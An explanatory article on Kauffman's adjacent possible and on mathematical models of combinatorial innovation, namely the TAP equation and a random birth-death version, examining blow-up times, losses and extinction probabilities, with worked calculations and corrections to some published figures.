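# The adjacent possible and mathematical models of combinatorial technological explosion

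## What the adjacent possible is, and how combinations multiply

The adjacent possible is everything that does not yet exist but is one step away from what does. Stuart Kauffman, an American theoretical biologist, coined the term for molecules, and he and other writers have since extended it to species, tools, businesses and ideas. A step can be a chemical reaction, an evolutionary change or an act of invention, depending on the case. Each step adds something new, which usually brings other things within reach, so the adjacent possible keeps changing.

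Much of the interest in the idea comes from the history of technology. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, estimate that there were perhaps a dozen kinds of stone tool when toolmaking began some 2.6 million years ago. They suggest that the number of kinds of tool rose to several hundred by the time of the Cro-Magnon people, 50,000 to 15,000 years ago, to thousands in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago, and to billions today. These are rough guesses, and kinds of smartphone app can't be counted the way archaeologists count kinds of stone scraper, but the general pattern is familiar. Very little changed for a very long time, and then the number rose steeply. Steel and colleagues think combination can explain this pattern. People make new things by putting existing things together, and the number of ways to do that grows much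 faster than the number of things. Mathematical models based on this idea predict a long plateau followed by an explosion. How believable they are depends a good deal on what exactly is multiplying.

### From molecules to goods

Kauffman set out the chemical definition in *The Nonergodic Universe*, a chapter of his book *Investigations* (2000). He calls the set of all kinds of organic molecules on or near the Earth, out to about twice the distance of the Moon, "the actual". He represents reactions as a graph, with a node for each kind of molecule and links from each reaction's ingredients to its products. The adjacent possible is the set of molecules that are not in the actual but could be made from its members in a single reaction. A molecule two reactions away joins the adjacent possible only once the intermediate molecule is part of the actual.

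*Molecular autonomous agents* (Kauffman, 2003) illustrates the adjacent possible with a box of 1,000 kinds of organic molecule that react with one another. Any product that was not among the original thousand was in their adjacent possible. Once a few such products have formed, the box holds more than 1,000 kinds, and a different set of molecules is one reaction away. Kauffman estimates that the early Earth had a few hundred kinds of organic molecule and that the biosphere now has trillions. He also conjectured that biospheres expand into the adjacent possible about as fast as they can without destroying their own organisation, and repeated this in a talk, *The Adjacent Possible* (2003).

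If every pair of molecules can undergo at least one reaction, as Kauffman supposes, the number of reactions grows roughly as the square of the number of kinds of molecule. A box of 1,000 kinds contains 499,500 different pairs. Many of those reactions may yield something already in the box, so this figure is not an estimate of the number of new molecules. Still, with so many possible reactions, the new molecules one reaction away can far outnumber those already in the box. Kauffman and Roli (2024) build on this idea in *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* to argue that the number of kinds of molecule would rise slowly at first and then very quickly.

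Kauffman also applies the adjacent possible to species and goods. In a 2011 essay for American public radio, *Is The Adjacent Possible Ontologically Real?*, carried by the Kentucky station WEKU, he describes the swim bladder, an organ that lets a fish hover at a chosen depth and that evolved, he writes, from the lungs of lungfish. Once fish had swim bladders, a bacterium could evolve to live only inside them. Natural selection may well have shaped the bladder, but it did not act to create a home for the bacterium. His commercial example is a business that Apple presumably did not have in mind when it made the iPad. A man in a tiny Japanese flat with 2,000 books and a new baby scanned the books into his iPad and sold the paper copies, then realised that other cramped families would pay for the same service.

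The lung and the tablet computer each acquired a new use, which is not a combination in the simple sense in which two molecules combine. Kauffman concludes from such cases that nobody can list the adjacent possible of a biosphere or an economy in advance, because nobody can list all the possible uses of its parts. The models set this difficulty aside and count sets of components instead, treating each set as a candidate for something new.

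They also adopt Kauffman's distinction between enabling and causing, in which what exists "does not necessarily cause, but certainly enables" what comes next. Steel and colleagues illustrate it with spaceflight. The Space Shuttle and the International Space Station could not exist until someone had developed rockets. Robert Goddard's attempts to invent rocketry in the early twentieth century helped make both possible but did not cause either. Someone still had to want a shuttle, pay for it and build it.

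Steel and colleagues use the term loosely when they place the shuttle in the adjacent possible of Goddard's day. By the one-step definition, it was far outside. The shuttle depended on digital flight computers, for instance, and nobody had built a digital computer of any kind in the early twentieth century. A slightly better rocket was one step away from Goddard's. The looser usage does little harm in conversation, but a model that adds new items step by step needs the strict definition.

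### The older claim about inventions

The idea that inventions are built from earlier inventions is much older than Kauffman's term. The American sociologist William Ogburn made it central to his 1922 book *Social Change*. In the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, an appreciation first published in 1959, Otis Dudley Duncan summarises Ogburn's argument that inventions mostly recombine or modify existing elements of a culture. A larger stock of elements, which Ogburn called the culture base, allows more new combinations, so the stock tends to grow exponentially.

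Ogburn went further than Kauffman in seeing a certain inevitability in invention. He held that when the culture base is adequate, the invention comes. His evidence was the long record of people who had made the same invention independently at about the same time, such as Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray with the telephone. This record suggests that the state of technology matters more than the individual inventor. It is weaker evidence for inevitability, since it doesn't include inventions that were possible but that nobody made. The wheel puzzled Ogburn himself, who thought it had very probably appeared only once.

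Economists arrived at the same starting point. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) credits the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter with first describing economic development as a matter of new combinations, and connects his view directly to the adjacent possible. The economist W. Brian Arthur gives the modern statement in *Combinatorial Evolution*, where new elements arise from combinations of earlier ones and then serve as building blocks themselves. This reuse matters for the mathematics because if inventions never became components, the stock of parts would stay fixed and people would eventually run out of new combinations.

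Ogburn's reasoning, at least as Duncan reports it, has a gap. If the number of inventions each year is proportional to the stock of elements, the stock grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. But the number of combinations grows faster than the stock.

### Counting combinations

An economy with 100 components has 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 possible pairs. There are 100 choices for the first component and 99 for the second, and we divide by two because the order doesn't matter. The number of possible triples is 100 × 99 × 98 ÷ 6 = 161,700, where we divide by six because the same three components can be picked in six orders. In general, the number of sets of size k that can be drawn from n components, written C(n, k), is n × (n − 1) × … × (n − k + 1) divided by k × (k − 1) × … × 1.

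| Size of set | From 100 components | Added by component 101 | From 200 components |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two | 4,950 | 100 | 19,900 |
| Three | 161,700 | 4,950 | 1,313,400 |
| Four | 3,921,225 | 161,700 | 64,684,950 |

Component 101 forms a new pair with each of the 100 old components, a new triple with each of the 4,950 old pairs, and a new set of four with each of the 161,700 old triples. The larger the stock of components, the more new combinations each addition creates. Doubling the stock multiplies the number of pairs by about four, triples by about eight, and sets of four by more than sixteen.

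If sets can be any size, one hundred components form about 1.27 × 10^30 different sets, and each extra component doubles that number. Most of these sets have around fifty members, but people rarely invent by combining fifty random parts. A model's behaviour therefore depends heavily on how much weight it gives to large sets. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *Biocosmology*, model combinatorial innovation with the TAP equation, which adds new items in proportion to the number of combinations of existing ones.

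The count is crude in other ways. It ignores arrangement, although the same parts in a different order can make a different machine. It ignores repetition, so a bicycle's two wheels count as one component. It also includes combinations that people made long ago. The first two errors make the count of new possibilities too low and the third makes it too high, but none of them changes the main point that combinations outgrow components.

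### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Let M stand for variety, the number of distinct kinds of item in existence. In linear growth, M rises by the same amount every year. In exponential growth, it rises by the same percentage every year, so its doubling time is constant. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises as M rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the table, all three start with 100 kinds of item, initially add 10 a year, and grow continuously.

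| Year | Linear (10 a year) | Exponential (10% of M a year) | Hyperbolic (M² ÷ 1,000 a year) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 150 | 165 | 200 |
| 8 | 180 | 223 | 500 |
| 9 | 190 | 246 | 1,000 |
| 9.9 | 199 | 269 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 272 | no finite value |

The doubling times explain the last row. The exponential curve doubles every 6.9 years, so it eventually passes any finite number, but infinitely many doublings would take infinitely long. The hyperbolic curve takes five years to double the first time, two and a half the second, and one and a quarter the third. Infinitely many of these doublings fit into ten years, because 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … adds up to 10. Equivalently, 1 ÷ M starts at 0.01 and falls by exactly 0.001 a year, so it reaches zero in year 10, when M becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this a blow-up, or a finite-time singularity. Steel and colleagues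 make the same distinction for random growth processes: when each item gives rise to new ones at a constant rate, the total tends to infinity but does not explode.

Pairs alone are enough to cross that line. For large M, there are roughly M² ÷ 2 pairs. If a fixed share of them yields something new each year, M's yearly increase is proportional to M². The hyperbolic column roughly shows the case where one pair in 500 yields a new item every year. Including triples and larger sets only makes the explosion happen sooner.

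No real stock of goods can become infinite, so the model must stop describing the world by its blow-up date. The exponential and hyperbolic curves are also hard to tell apart early on. After two years the exponential column would stand at 122 and the hyperbolic one at 125, a difference too small to detect in any historical record of tools. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) nevertheless reports that innovation often follows hyperbolic trends, and proposes combination as the shared explanation for cases ranging from milestones of biological evolution to patents.

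### Possible, tried and useful

The arithmetic so far covers possible combinations. The number of combinations people try, and the number of those that prove useful, matter at least as much.

The number of possible combinations can far exceed the number that could ever be tried. Proteins are chains of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds, so a chain of 200 has 20^200 possible sequences, or about 10^260. Kauffman compares this with a very generous estimate of how many the universe could have built. He assumes that all of its roughly 10^80 particles have interacted in pairs, regardless of distance, once every femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) since the Big Bang, which gives about 10^193 interactions. Even if each interaction produced a different protein, the universe would need to repeat its whole history about 10^67 times to make every sequence once. Almost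 none of these sequences will ever exist, even though chemists can make any single one they choose.

In technology the numbers are smaller, but the problem is the same. A workshop with 100 components and the capacity to build and test 1,000 combinations a year would need about five years to try all the pairs, 162 years for the triples and nearly 4,000 years for the sets of four. If one trial in a hundred gives something useful, the workshop at first adds ten new items a year. If it continues to make 1,000 trials a year, its stock follows the linear column of the table, however fast the possible combinations multiply. If it makes ten trials a year for each item in stock, its growth follows the exponential column. For hyperbolic growth, it must try about a fifth of all pairs every year, which means some ten million trials a year once it has 10,000 items.

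Inventors do not choose their trials at random. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* finds that texts that describe two technologies separately begin to share vocabulary and meaning years before the technologies appear together in a patent. Concentrating on neighbouring technologies may therefore make each trial much more likely to succeed than in a blind search, but it does not change the number of trials.

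The models usually combine the last two quantities into one. Their success rate, α, is the share of combinations of a given size that yield a new item in one time step. A combination can fail to yield one because it does not work or because nobody has tried it. Holding α constant while M grows therefore assumes that trials keep pace with possibilities and that later combinations are as promising as earlier ones, and neither assumption is obvious. Kauffman (2011), in another radio essay, estimates that an economy with N goods has about N² candidates for new ones, and admits that nobody knows how the number with real uses changes as N grows. If the useful share of pairs stays fixed, useful pairs grow as N². If the share falls as 1/N, useful pairs grow only in proportion to N, and even an economy that tried every pair every year would get exponential growth and no blow-up.

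## The TAP equation and why it blows up

The TAP equation leaves testing capacity out and gives each size of combination a fixed success rate. What remains is a rule for getting from one time step to the next. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2024), in *The TAP equation*, a paper they first released in 2022, write a rule equivalent to this one:

M(t + 1) = (1 − μ) × M(t) + α₂ × C(M(t), 2) + α₃ × C(M(t), 3) + …

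M(t) is the variety at step t. The loss rate, μ, is the share of items that disappear in one step, so the first term gives the number that survive. Each of the other terms is the number of sets of one size (pairs, triples and so on) multiplied by the success rate for that size. The last term covers the single set that contains every item. As M grows, there are more sets of each size and more sizes.

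The sum starts with pairs because the first term already counts the single items. Some versions start with single items, on the grounds that people can develop a new tool from one old tool. The equation is deterministic, but Steel and colleagues have built a version in which items appear and disappear at random times.

### From two items to 10^38

If every size has the same success rate, α, there is no need to add up the terms one by one. Each item is either in a set or out of it, so M items form 2^M sets. Leaving out the M single items and the empty set gives 2^M − M − 1 combinations, and the equation becomes:

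M(t + 1) = (1 − μ) × M(t) + α × (2^M(t) − M(t) − 1)

Suppose every combination succeeds and nothing is lost, so α = 1 and μ = 0. Two items form one pair, bringing the total to three. Three items form three pairs and one triple, bringing the total to seven. Seven items form 120 combinations, bringing the total to 127. The next total is 2^127 − 1, or about 10^38, and the one after that has more than 10^37 digits.

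The equation counts the original pair again at every step, as if the pair could yield a new item each time, but correcting for these repeats barely slows the growth.

With a lower success rate, the equation produces fractions. If α is 0.01, two items yield a hundredth of a new item in the first step, and M becomes 2.01. Steel and colleagues object that nobody can say how many pairs 2.01 items form. The formula with 2^M also works with fractions, which can reasonably be read as rough averages over many possible histories. However, these fractions account for much of the slow start.

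### The halving argument

Cortês and colleagues estimate the length of the plateau from the time it takes to add one item. With two items and α = 0.01, the equation adds 0.01 of an item per step, so adding a whole item takes at most 100 steps.

The new item then at least doubles the number of combinations. The old ones remain, adding the new item to each gives as many again, and pairing it with each of the M old items gives M more. Each wait is therefore at most half as long as the one before, so the waits add up to at most 100 + 50 + 25 + … = 200 steps, no matter how many items we count. In general, the blow-up comes within twice the wait for the first new item.

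When Cortês and colleagues ran the equation with these values, M passed 10^10, their working definition of blow-up, after 85 steps. The estimate of 200 is so high partly because doubling greatly understates how fast combinations increase when there are few items. The third item raises the number of combinations from one to four. Growth also speeds up before that item is complete, and at 2.5 items the equation already adds more than twice as much per step as at two.

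Calculus can account for both effects. If M grows continuously instead of in jumps, it takes about 51 steps to go from two to three, another 15 to reach four, six more to reach five and fewer than three to reach six. It then goes from six to infinity in about two and a half steps. The total is 78 steps, and the first new item takes two thirds of them.

Lowering α mostly stretches the time scale. With α = 0.0001, the simulated blow-up comes after 7,800 steps, again far below the estimate of 20,000. With ten starting items and the same α, the estimate and the simulation both give 20 steps, but the match is partly luck. The continuous calculation gives about 14, and the simulation's other six or so come from dividing time into steps. With ten items and α = 0.01, the estimate is a fifth of a step, but the simulation can only move in whole steps, and its reported figure is four.

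The next total also depends only on the current one, so once M reaches ten, the rest of the curve is the same whether M started at ten or reached it after a very long plateau.

### When larger combinations succeed less often

If the success rate is the same for sets of every size, fifty random parts are as likely to combine successfully as two, which is hard to believe. Cortês and colleagues therefore also study a version in which each component after the first divides the success rate by a fixed number, a. Pairs succeed at a rate of α/a, triples at α/a², and sets of four at α/a³.

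If α = 1 and a = 100, a stock of 100 items yields about 50 new items per step from pairs, 16 from triples and four from sets of four. A stock of 1,000 items yields about 5,000 from pairs, 17,000 from triples and 41,000 from sets of four. The penalty limits the contribution of larger sets while M is small, but the number of those sets eventually grows enough to outweigh it. In this version the sum grows roughly as (1 + 1/a)^M, which is still exponential in M.

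While M is much smaller than a, pairs do nearly all the work, and the length of the plateau is easy to calculate. There are M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so the wait for one more item is about 2a ÷ (αM(M − 1)) steps. To add up the waits, note that 1 ÷ (M(M − 1)) equals 1 ÷ (M − 1) minus 1 ÷ M. Starting from M₀ items, the sum is

(1/(M₀ − 1) − 1/M₀) + (1/M₀ − 1/(M₀ + 1)) + …

and everything cancels except 1/(M₀ − 1). The blow-up time is therefore 2a ÷ (α(M₀ − 1)).

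In exponential growth, by contrast, the waits shrink only in proportion to 1/M, and their sum has no upper limit.

Cortês and colleagues give the blow-up time as a ÷ (α(M₀ − 1)), which is half of what their definitions imply. The table compares both formulas with their simulations, all with α = 1 and no losses. The fourth column shows the blow-up time if M grows continuously from pairs alone, which is (2a/α) × ln(M₀/(M₀ − 1)).

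| Starting items, a | Published formula | Twice that | Continuous growth | Simulated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2, 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,386 | 1,392 |
| 6, 10,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 3,646 | 3,600 |
| 10, 1,000 | 111 | 222 | 211 | 216 |
| 100, 10,000 | 101 | 202 | 201 | 206 |

The doubled formula is clearly better for six or more starting items. For two starting items it is worse than the published formula, because it keeps the growth rate constant until a whole item has been added, and the first item again takes up much of the time. The logarithmic formula is within 3% in every row.

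The mistake does not affect the paper's main point that the plateau lengthens in proportion to a. Making large combinations harder therefore postpones the explosion without preventing it, and the equation can produce a plateau of almost any length, depending on a and α. A long plateau in the historical record is thus weak evidence for the equation unless a and α can be measured independently.

### Losses that almost balance the gains

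Losses can stop the explosion if they outweigh the gains at the start. In the version with a single success rate, M₀ items lose μM₀ per step and gain α(2^M₀ − M₀ − 1). The two are equal when

μ = α(2^M₀ − M₀ − 1) ÷ M₀

For two items and α = 0.01, the critical loss rate is 0.005, or half a percent per step. Above this rate, variety falls, which leaves fewer combinations to replace the next losses, and M falls towards zero. Below it, variety rises and gains exceed losses by a growing margin.

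The critical rate rises quickly as the number of items grows. With α still at 0.01, it is 0.013 for three items, 0.095 for six and 1.013 for ten. A loss rate can't exceed 1, so no loss rate can prevent the blow-up once there are ten or more items. Even if every old item were lost at each step, the new ones would more than replace them.

It might seem that a loss rate just below critical could hold the system on its plateau almost indefinitely. Cortês and colleagues tried this with two items and α = 0.01:

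| Loss rate per step | Steps to blow-up |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 85 |
| 0.001 | 94 |
| 0.004 | 167 |
| 0.0049 | 327 |
| 0.00499 | 504 |
| 0.004999 | 686 |
| 0.01 | never |

Each extra 9 brings the loss rate ten times closer to critical but delays the blow-up by only about 180 steps, because any imbalance compounds. Suppose M is slightly above two. The excess raises the gains by about 1.8% of its own size per step and the losses by only 0.5%, so it grows by nearly 1.3% per step and becomes ten times larger in about 182 steps. An initial imbalance a tenth as large therefore takes only about 182 more steps to reach the same size. Delaying the blow-up by 1,820 steps would require tuning the loss rate to ten more decimal places, and no real loss rate is anywhere near that steady.

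Cortês and colleagues conclude that the loss rate is not a very crucial parameter. This is fair for the timing of the explosion, since losses well below the critical rate barely affect it and losses near that rate matter only briefly. But when there are few items, the loss rate also determines whether an explosion happens at all. In the random version of the model, a run that starts close to the point where gains and losses balance may or may not explode, depending on chance.

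### Steady growth before the explosion

New things do not always come from combining existing ones. Cortês and colleagues give the example of a new Beyblade, a toy spinning top, whose designers may only want to fix a fault in the previous model. Most biological change is of this kind too. Dogs evolve through mutation and breeding with other dogs, never by merging their genome with that of a plant they have eaten.

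The two-scale version of the equation therefore adds a term α₁M for items that develop from a single predecessor, with α₁ much larger than α, the success rate for combinations. Losses, μM, are also proportional to M, so only the difference α₁ − μ matters. When this difference is positive, variety grows exponentially from the start and the plateau disappears.

Combinations start to dominate growth when they add about as many new items per step as single items do, which happens when α × 2^M is roughly equal to α₁M. Cortês and colleagues use α₁ = 0.01, α = 10^-6 and no losses. With these values, the two contributions are equal at about 17 items. The researchers estimate that the blow-up occurs near step 210, which closely matches their full calculation. The next table shows the equation's results starting from two items, with and without combinations.

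| Step | 1% growth alone | With combinations |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 200 | 14.6 | 15.0 |
| 210 | 16.2 | 17.2 |
| 218 | 17.5 | about 27 |
| 220 | 17.9 | more than 10^30 |

If each step is a year, an observer at step 200 would have seen two centuries of steady 1% growth. The total would be only 2 or 3% above the exponential trend, less than the error in most historical data. Twenty steps later, the equation gives totals too large to be realistic.

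For a system of this kind, a long record of steady exponential growth is not evidence that growth will stay exponential or that it will explode, because a system with no combinations would leave nearly the same record.

Knowing how each item originated would be more informative than knowing the total. At step 200, combinations already supply between a sixth and a fifth of new items, up from about half a percent at step 150. Someone who could sort inventions by origin would detect the change well before it appeared in the curve. That would be difficult in this example, because the system gains only about one item every five or six steps, but a larger system might provide enough cases.

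Cortês and colleagues see this as a warning about the environment. If the equation governs economic development, and development drives environmental damage, nobody could predict when the blow-up would come until it had already begun. Both are large assumptions, and their paper does not fit the equation to any environmental data.

### Infinity and the length of a step

So far "blow-up" has meant passing 10^10 in the simulations and reaching infinity in the calculations with continuous growth. In the step-by-step equation, M never reaches infinity, because a finite number of items forms a finite number of combinations, so M remains finite after every step.

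To get infinity, one has to let the steps shrink to nothing. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* does this by shortening the time step and lowering the success and loss rates in the same proportion, so that the amount of change per unit of time stays the same. With one success rate for all sizes and no losses, the result is approximately

dM/dt = α × 2^M

In words, M grows at a speed that doubles with every added item. It follows that 2^(−M) falls at a constant rate, α × ln 2, much as 1 ÷ M fell at a constant rate in the example of hyperbolic growth. The solution is

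M(t) = log₂ [1 ÷ (2^(−M₀) − α × ln 2 × t)]

and M becomes infinite when the expression in round brackets reaches zero, at t = 2^(−M₀) ÷ (α × ln 2). For two items and α = 0.01 that is step 36. The earlier continuous calculation gave 78 because it started from pairs. This one includes single items and rounds the number of sets up to 2^M, so it begins with four sources of novelty where Cortês and colleagues have one. The difference matters for two items and becomes negligible for twenty.

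Because of the logarithm, M stays small until the last instant before the date when it becomes infinite. It is only about 7 one step before that date, about 17 a thousandth of a step before, and about 27 a millionth of a step before. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) says that the process has a pole, but this is strictly true only of simpler cases such as growth from pairs alone, where M rises roughly as one divided by the time remaining. With all combinations allowed, only the growth rate of M follows this hyperbolic curve.

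In the step-by-step equation, the rate of growth stays fixed until the end of each step. This hardly matters while doubling takes many steps, but once it takes less than one, the step-by-step and continuous versions give very different results. In the case starting with two items, with α = 0.01 and a sum that starts from pairs, the continuous version reaches infinity at step 78, when the step-by-step version has only about six items. The step-by-step version passes 10 billion within another six steps or so. From then on, each total is roughly α × 2^M, where M is the previous total. Mathematicians call this repeated exponentiation tetration.

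A step in the equation can be read as the delay before a new item can be used as a component. In the continuous version, that delay is zero. Any fixed minimum delay, however short, keeps the total finite at every date, because only a finite stock can be combined during the delay. Real inventions always have such a delay, because people have to build them and hear about them. But the step-by-step version is still not a better forecast, because it can produce a stock of 2^(10^38) goods, which is as impossible as an infinite one.

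*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* uses the distinction between continuous and discrete models to forecast past a blow-up date. It takes 27 supposed milestones of cosmic and human history, from the first stars to the internet, and fits a continuous model in which they become infinitely frequent in about 2058, give or take 18 years. It then uses a discrete model, which moves forward one milestone at a time, to put the next two in about 2045 and 2065. Since 2065 is after the blow-up date, the paper concludes that the idea of a singularity does not apply to the discrete model.

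That conclusion holds for steps of fixed length, but the steps in this forecast are the waits between milestones, and each is about a third shorter than the one before. The first wait starts in 1970 and lasts 45 years, the next two last 30 and 20, and the infinite series adds up to about 133 years. The method would therefore place infinitely many milestones before about 2103 if it were continued indefinitely, so it delays the singularity by about 45 years but does not remove it.

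## The equation with random invention and loss

Steel and colleagues set out to replace the equation in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018). In its original form, the equation had no term for losses because it described only the net increase in the variety of goods. Steel and colleagues also objected that it allowed fractional items and left out chance, since biologists usually model evolution as a random process. Their replacement, the combinatorial formation model, has only whole items, which appear and disappear at random moments.

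### One item at a time

Suppose n items exist. In any very short interval, each set of i items has a small chance of yielding a new item, equal to the success rate for that size, α_i, times the length of the interval. Each item also has a small chance of disappearing, equal to μ times the length of the interval. All these chances are independent. Adding up the success rates of all the sets gives the total rate at which new items appear:

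λ_n = α₁ × n + α₂ × C(n, 2) + α₃ × C(n, 3) + …

Items disappear at a total rate of μn. The next event is therefore a loss with probability μn ÷ (λ_n + μn), and otherwise a new item. Either way the stock changes by one, and the calculation repeats with the new number. A stock that falls to zero stays there, because nothing is left to combine.

Without losses, the stock can only climb. If new items appear at a rate of a tenth of an item per step, the wait for the next one averages ten steps, and in general the mean wait with n items is 1/λ_n. The time to explosion, T, is the total of all the waits, and the mean of a total is the total of the means:

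mean of T = 1/λ_M₀ + 1/λ_(M₀+1) + 1/λ_(M₀+2) + …

This does the same job as the halving argument for the deterministic equation, but it gives an exact mean instead of an upper limit.

### When infinitely many waits fit into a finite time

The Feller–Lundberg theorem uses the same sum to test for explosion. Gottfried and Großkinsky (2024), in *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns*, state it for any random process that grows one item at a time. The process reaches infinity in a finite time if the sum of 1/λ_n is finite, and never does if the sum is infinite.

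When new items appear in proportion to n, the sum is infinite and growth is only exponential. A slightly faster rate, proportional to n × (ln n)², makes the sum finite and growth faster than exponential. At that rate, the average yield per item only quadruples as the stock grows from a thousand to a million.

The test is easily passed even if only pairs yield new items. In that case, λ_n is α₂ × n(n − 1)/2, and the waits cancel as before, leaving a mean time to explosion of 2 ÷ (α₂(M₀ − 1)). This is the doubled formula that gave too high a value for the deterministic equation. It is exact in the random model because the number of items is always a whole number. With two starting items and α₂ = 0.001, the mean is 2,000 steps.

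The mean poorly predicts how long a single run will take. Steel and colleagues point out that the pairs-only model, started from two items, mirrors a standard model in population genetics, in which the ancestral lines of many copies of a gene merge two at a time until one common ancestor remains. Results from that field give a standard deviation of about 1,077 steps in this example, more than half the mean. Most of this variation comes from the wait for the first new item.

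In the published version of their article, Steel and colleagues treat infinity as shorthand for a sudden rise to a very large number. They compare their model with a population equation, published in *Science* in 1960, that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They read the forecast as a warning of a sudden rise, not a literal prediction, since limits such as the planet's carrying capacity would keep the real population finite.

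### Ten items and a 1% success rate

For their worked example, Steel and colleagues set α_i = P × α^i, where P scales all the success rates together and each extra component multiplies the rate by α. They start with ten items and choose α = 0.01 and P = 1. A single item then yields a new one at a rate of 1% per step, a pair at 0.01%, and a triple at one in a million. The rates for all the sets add up to a simple expression:

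λ_n = P × ((1 + α)^n − 1)

With ten items this is 1.01^10 − 1, or about 0.105, so the first new item takes 9.6 steps on average. The mean time to explosion is 241.73 steps, spread very unevenly across the stages of growth.

| Growth of the stock | Mean number of steps |
|---|---:|
| 10 to 20 items | 67.4 |
| 20 to 50 | 79.5 |
| 50 to 100 | 48.2 |
| 100 to 200 | 31.8 |
| 200 to 500 | 14.2 |
| 500 to infinity | 0.7 |

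Combinations contribute little to the early growth. Of the 0.105 new items per step at the start, 0.1 come from single items, and combinations do not supply half of the new items until the stock reaches about 126. The plateau in the example is mostly ordinary 1% growth. Without combinations, the stock would still grow from 10 to 100 items, in 235 steps on average instead of 195, but it would never explode.

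Steel and colleagues also simulated the model. Their program moved in whole time steps, drew the numbers of new and lost items at random, and allowed combinations of at most four items. Ten runs without losses took an average of about 250 steps to reach 5,000 items, which they treated as infinity. This was eight steps more than the theory predicts. The cap on combinations accounts for about seven of them, because larger combinations would have sped up growth once there were a few hundred items. The simulated mean therefore agrees well with the theory.

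The paper's theoretical standard deviation of 12.26 steps is wrong, although it is close to the simulated value of 11.17. The waits are independent, so the variance of their total is the sum of their variances, and each wait has a standard deviation equal to its mean. The first two waits average 9.6 and 8.6 steps, which alone give a standard deviation of 12.9. All the waits together give about 27.8. The paper's formula for the variance is correct, but the calculation appears to have left out the multipliers 1, 2, 3 and so on from its successive terms, since omitting them gives exactly 12.26.

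The simulated figure is therefore puzzling, because if the true standard deviation is about 28, ten runs should show a spread as small as 11 less than 1% of the time. The correction also widens the range of plausible dates. Two standard deviations either side of the mean now cover about steps 186 to 297, compared with 217 to 266 using the published figure.

The mean number of items over many runs is infinite at any moment after the start, even in the middle of the plateau, because there is some chance, however small, that a run has already exploded. The deterministic curve is therefore better read as a typical history than as an average. Excluding the exploded runs makes the mean finite in the worked example but, by Gottfried and Großkinsky's results, it is still infinite in the pairs-only model. In that model the stock spends longer at each high number on its way to infinity, so a run is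 more likely to be at an enormous size at any given moment.

### Explode or die out

Steel and colleagues prove that when items can disappear, every run either explodes or loses all its items, so none can stay on the plateau for ever. This holds if pairs or some larger sets have a fixed success rate above zero.

The proof needs only two facts. If the stock is large enough, gains outweigh losses so heavily that the chance of exploding within the next step never falls below some fixed level. If the stock is smaller, there is always some chance that every item disappears within the next step and nothing replaces them. So at any size, the process has at least some minimum chance, p, of exploding or dying out in each step. The probability that it does neither for t steps is at most (1 − p)^t, which shrinks towards zero, and the mean time until it does one or the other is at most 1/p steps. The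 result still holds if the loss rate varies over time but stays below some ceiling.

Steel and colleagues kept the values from their example and added a loss rate of 0.01. Seven of ten runs exploded and three died out. The deterministic equation would explode every time with these values, since ten items gain 0.105 per step and lose only 0.1. But with so few items and such a small margin, a run of bad luck can wipe out the whole stock.

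Ten runs are too few to measure the odds, but they can be calculated. Bansaye and Méléard (2015), in *Some stochastic models for structured populations*, give an exact formula for processes of this kind. Let R_k be the product of the ratios of loss rate to gain rate, μn/λ_n, for every stock from one item to k, with R₀ = 1. The probability of extinction from M₀ items is then

(R_M₀ + R_(M₀+1) + …) ÷ (R₀ + R₁ + R₂ + …)

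For the simulated case this comes to about 49%, so three extinctions in ten is slightly lucky but unremarkable. The starting stock makes a great difference:

| Starting items | Probability of extinction |
|---:|---:|
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 49% |
| 20 | 17% |
| 40 | 0.5% |

Steel and colleagues remark that their runs could either explode or die out until they reached about 100 items. Under the exact formula, the risk of dying out is almost gone by 40 items.

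The loss rate matters even more, since raising it fourfold, from 0.005 to 0.02, turns almost certain explosion into almost certain extinction. Steel and colleagues show that the probability of extinction is at most (μ ÷ (Pα))^M₀ whenever μ is less than Pα. Halving the loss rate from 0.01 to 0.005 therefore brings the probability of extinction below one in a thousand. Doubling the rate from 0.01 to 0.02 makes losses exceed gains until the stock reaches about 126 items, and the chance of growing from ten items to that size is less than one in a quadrillion.

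### Whether takeoff is certain

Koppl and colleagues claim that takeoff has probability one, even if P is very low. To the objection that rulers or robbers who seize other people's goods discourage invention, they reply that this lowers P but only delays the explosion. That is correct for a model without losses, where a lower P lengthens every wait in the same proportion. It is wrong for a model with losses, because survival then depends on the ratio of losses to gains. Halving P doubles this ratio at every size, just as doubling μ does, and in the worked example it would reduce the chance of an explosion from about even to almost zero.

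With random losses, the theory supports only a conditional claim, that a stock of technologies will eventually explode if it never dies out. *Technological Evolution and the Inevitability of the Anthropocene* (2025), a ProSocial World essay on the same theory, makes the stronger claim of inevitability in its title but acknowledges that the version with losses can end in extinction.

Defenders of inevitability can reply that human societies had far more than ten kinds of tool long before the Industrial Revolution. With the rates in the example, a few hundred kinds would make extinction extremely unlikely. But the safe number depends on the rates, and a society with hundreds of kinds could still lose them all if it loses them faster than it invents new ones. The survival of our own stock is also weak evidence about the odds, because people whose technology had died out would not be around to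 study its takeoff.

The theorem also doesn't determine when the explosion happens. Steel and colleagues show that, for any moment after the start, a run that escapes extinction has some chance of exploding before that moment and some chance of exploding after it. Explaining why takeoff came around 1800 therefore requires actual values for the success and loss rates.

### Counting descendants

Because the simulation produces individual items, it can record which items were combined to make each one. Steel and colleagues count an item as a descendant of those items and of all their ancestors. In one run without losses, many items had few descendants and a few had very many.

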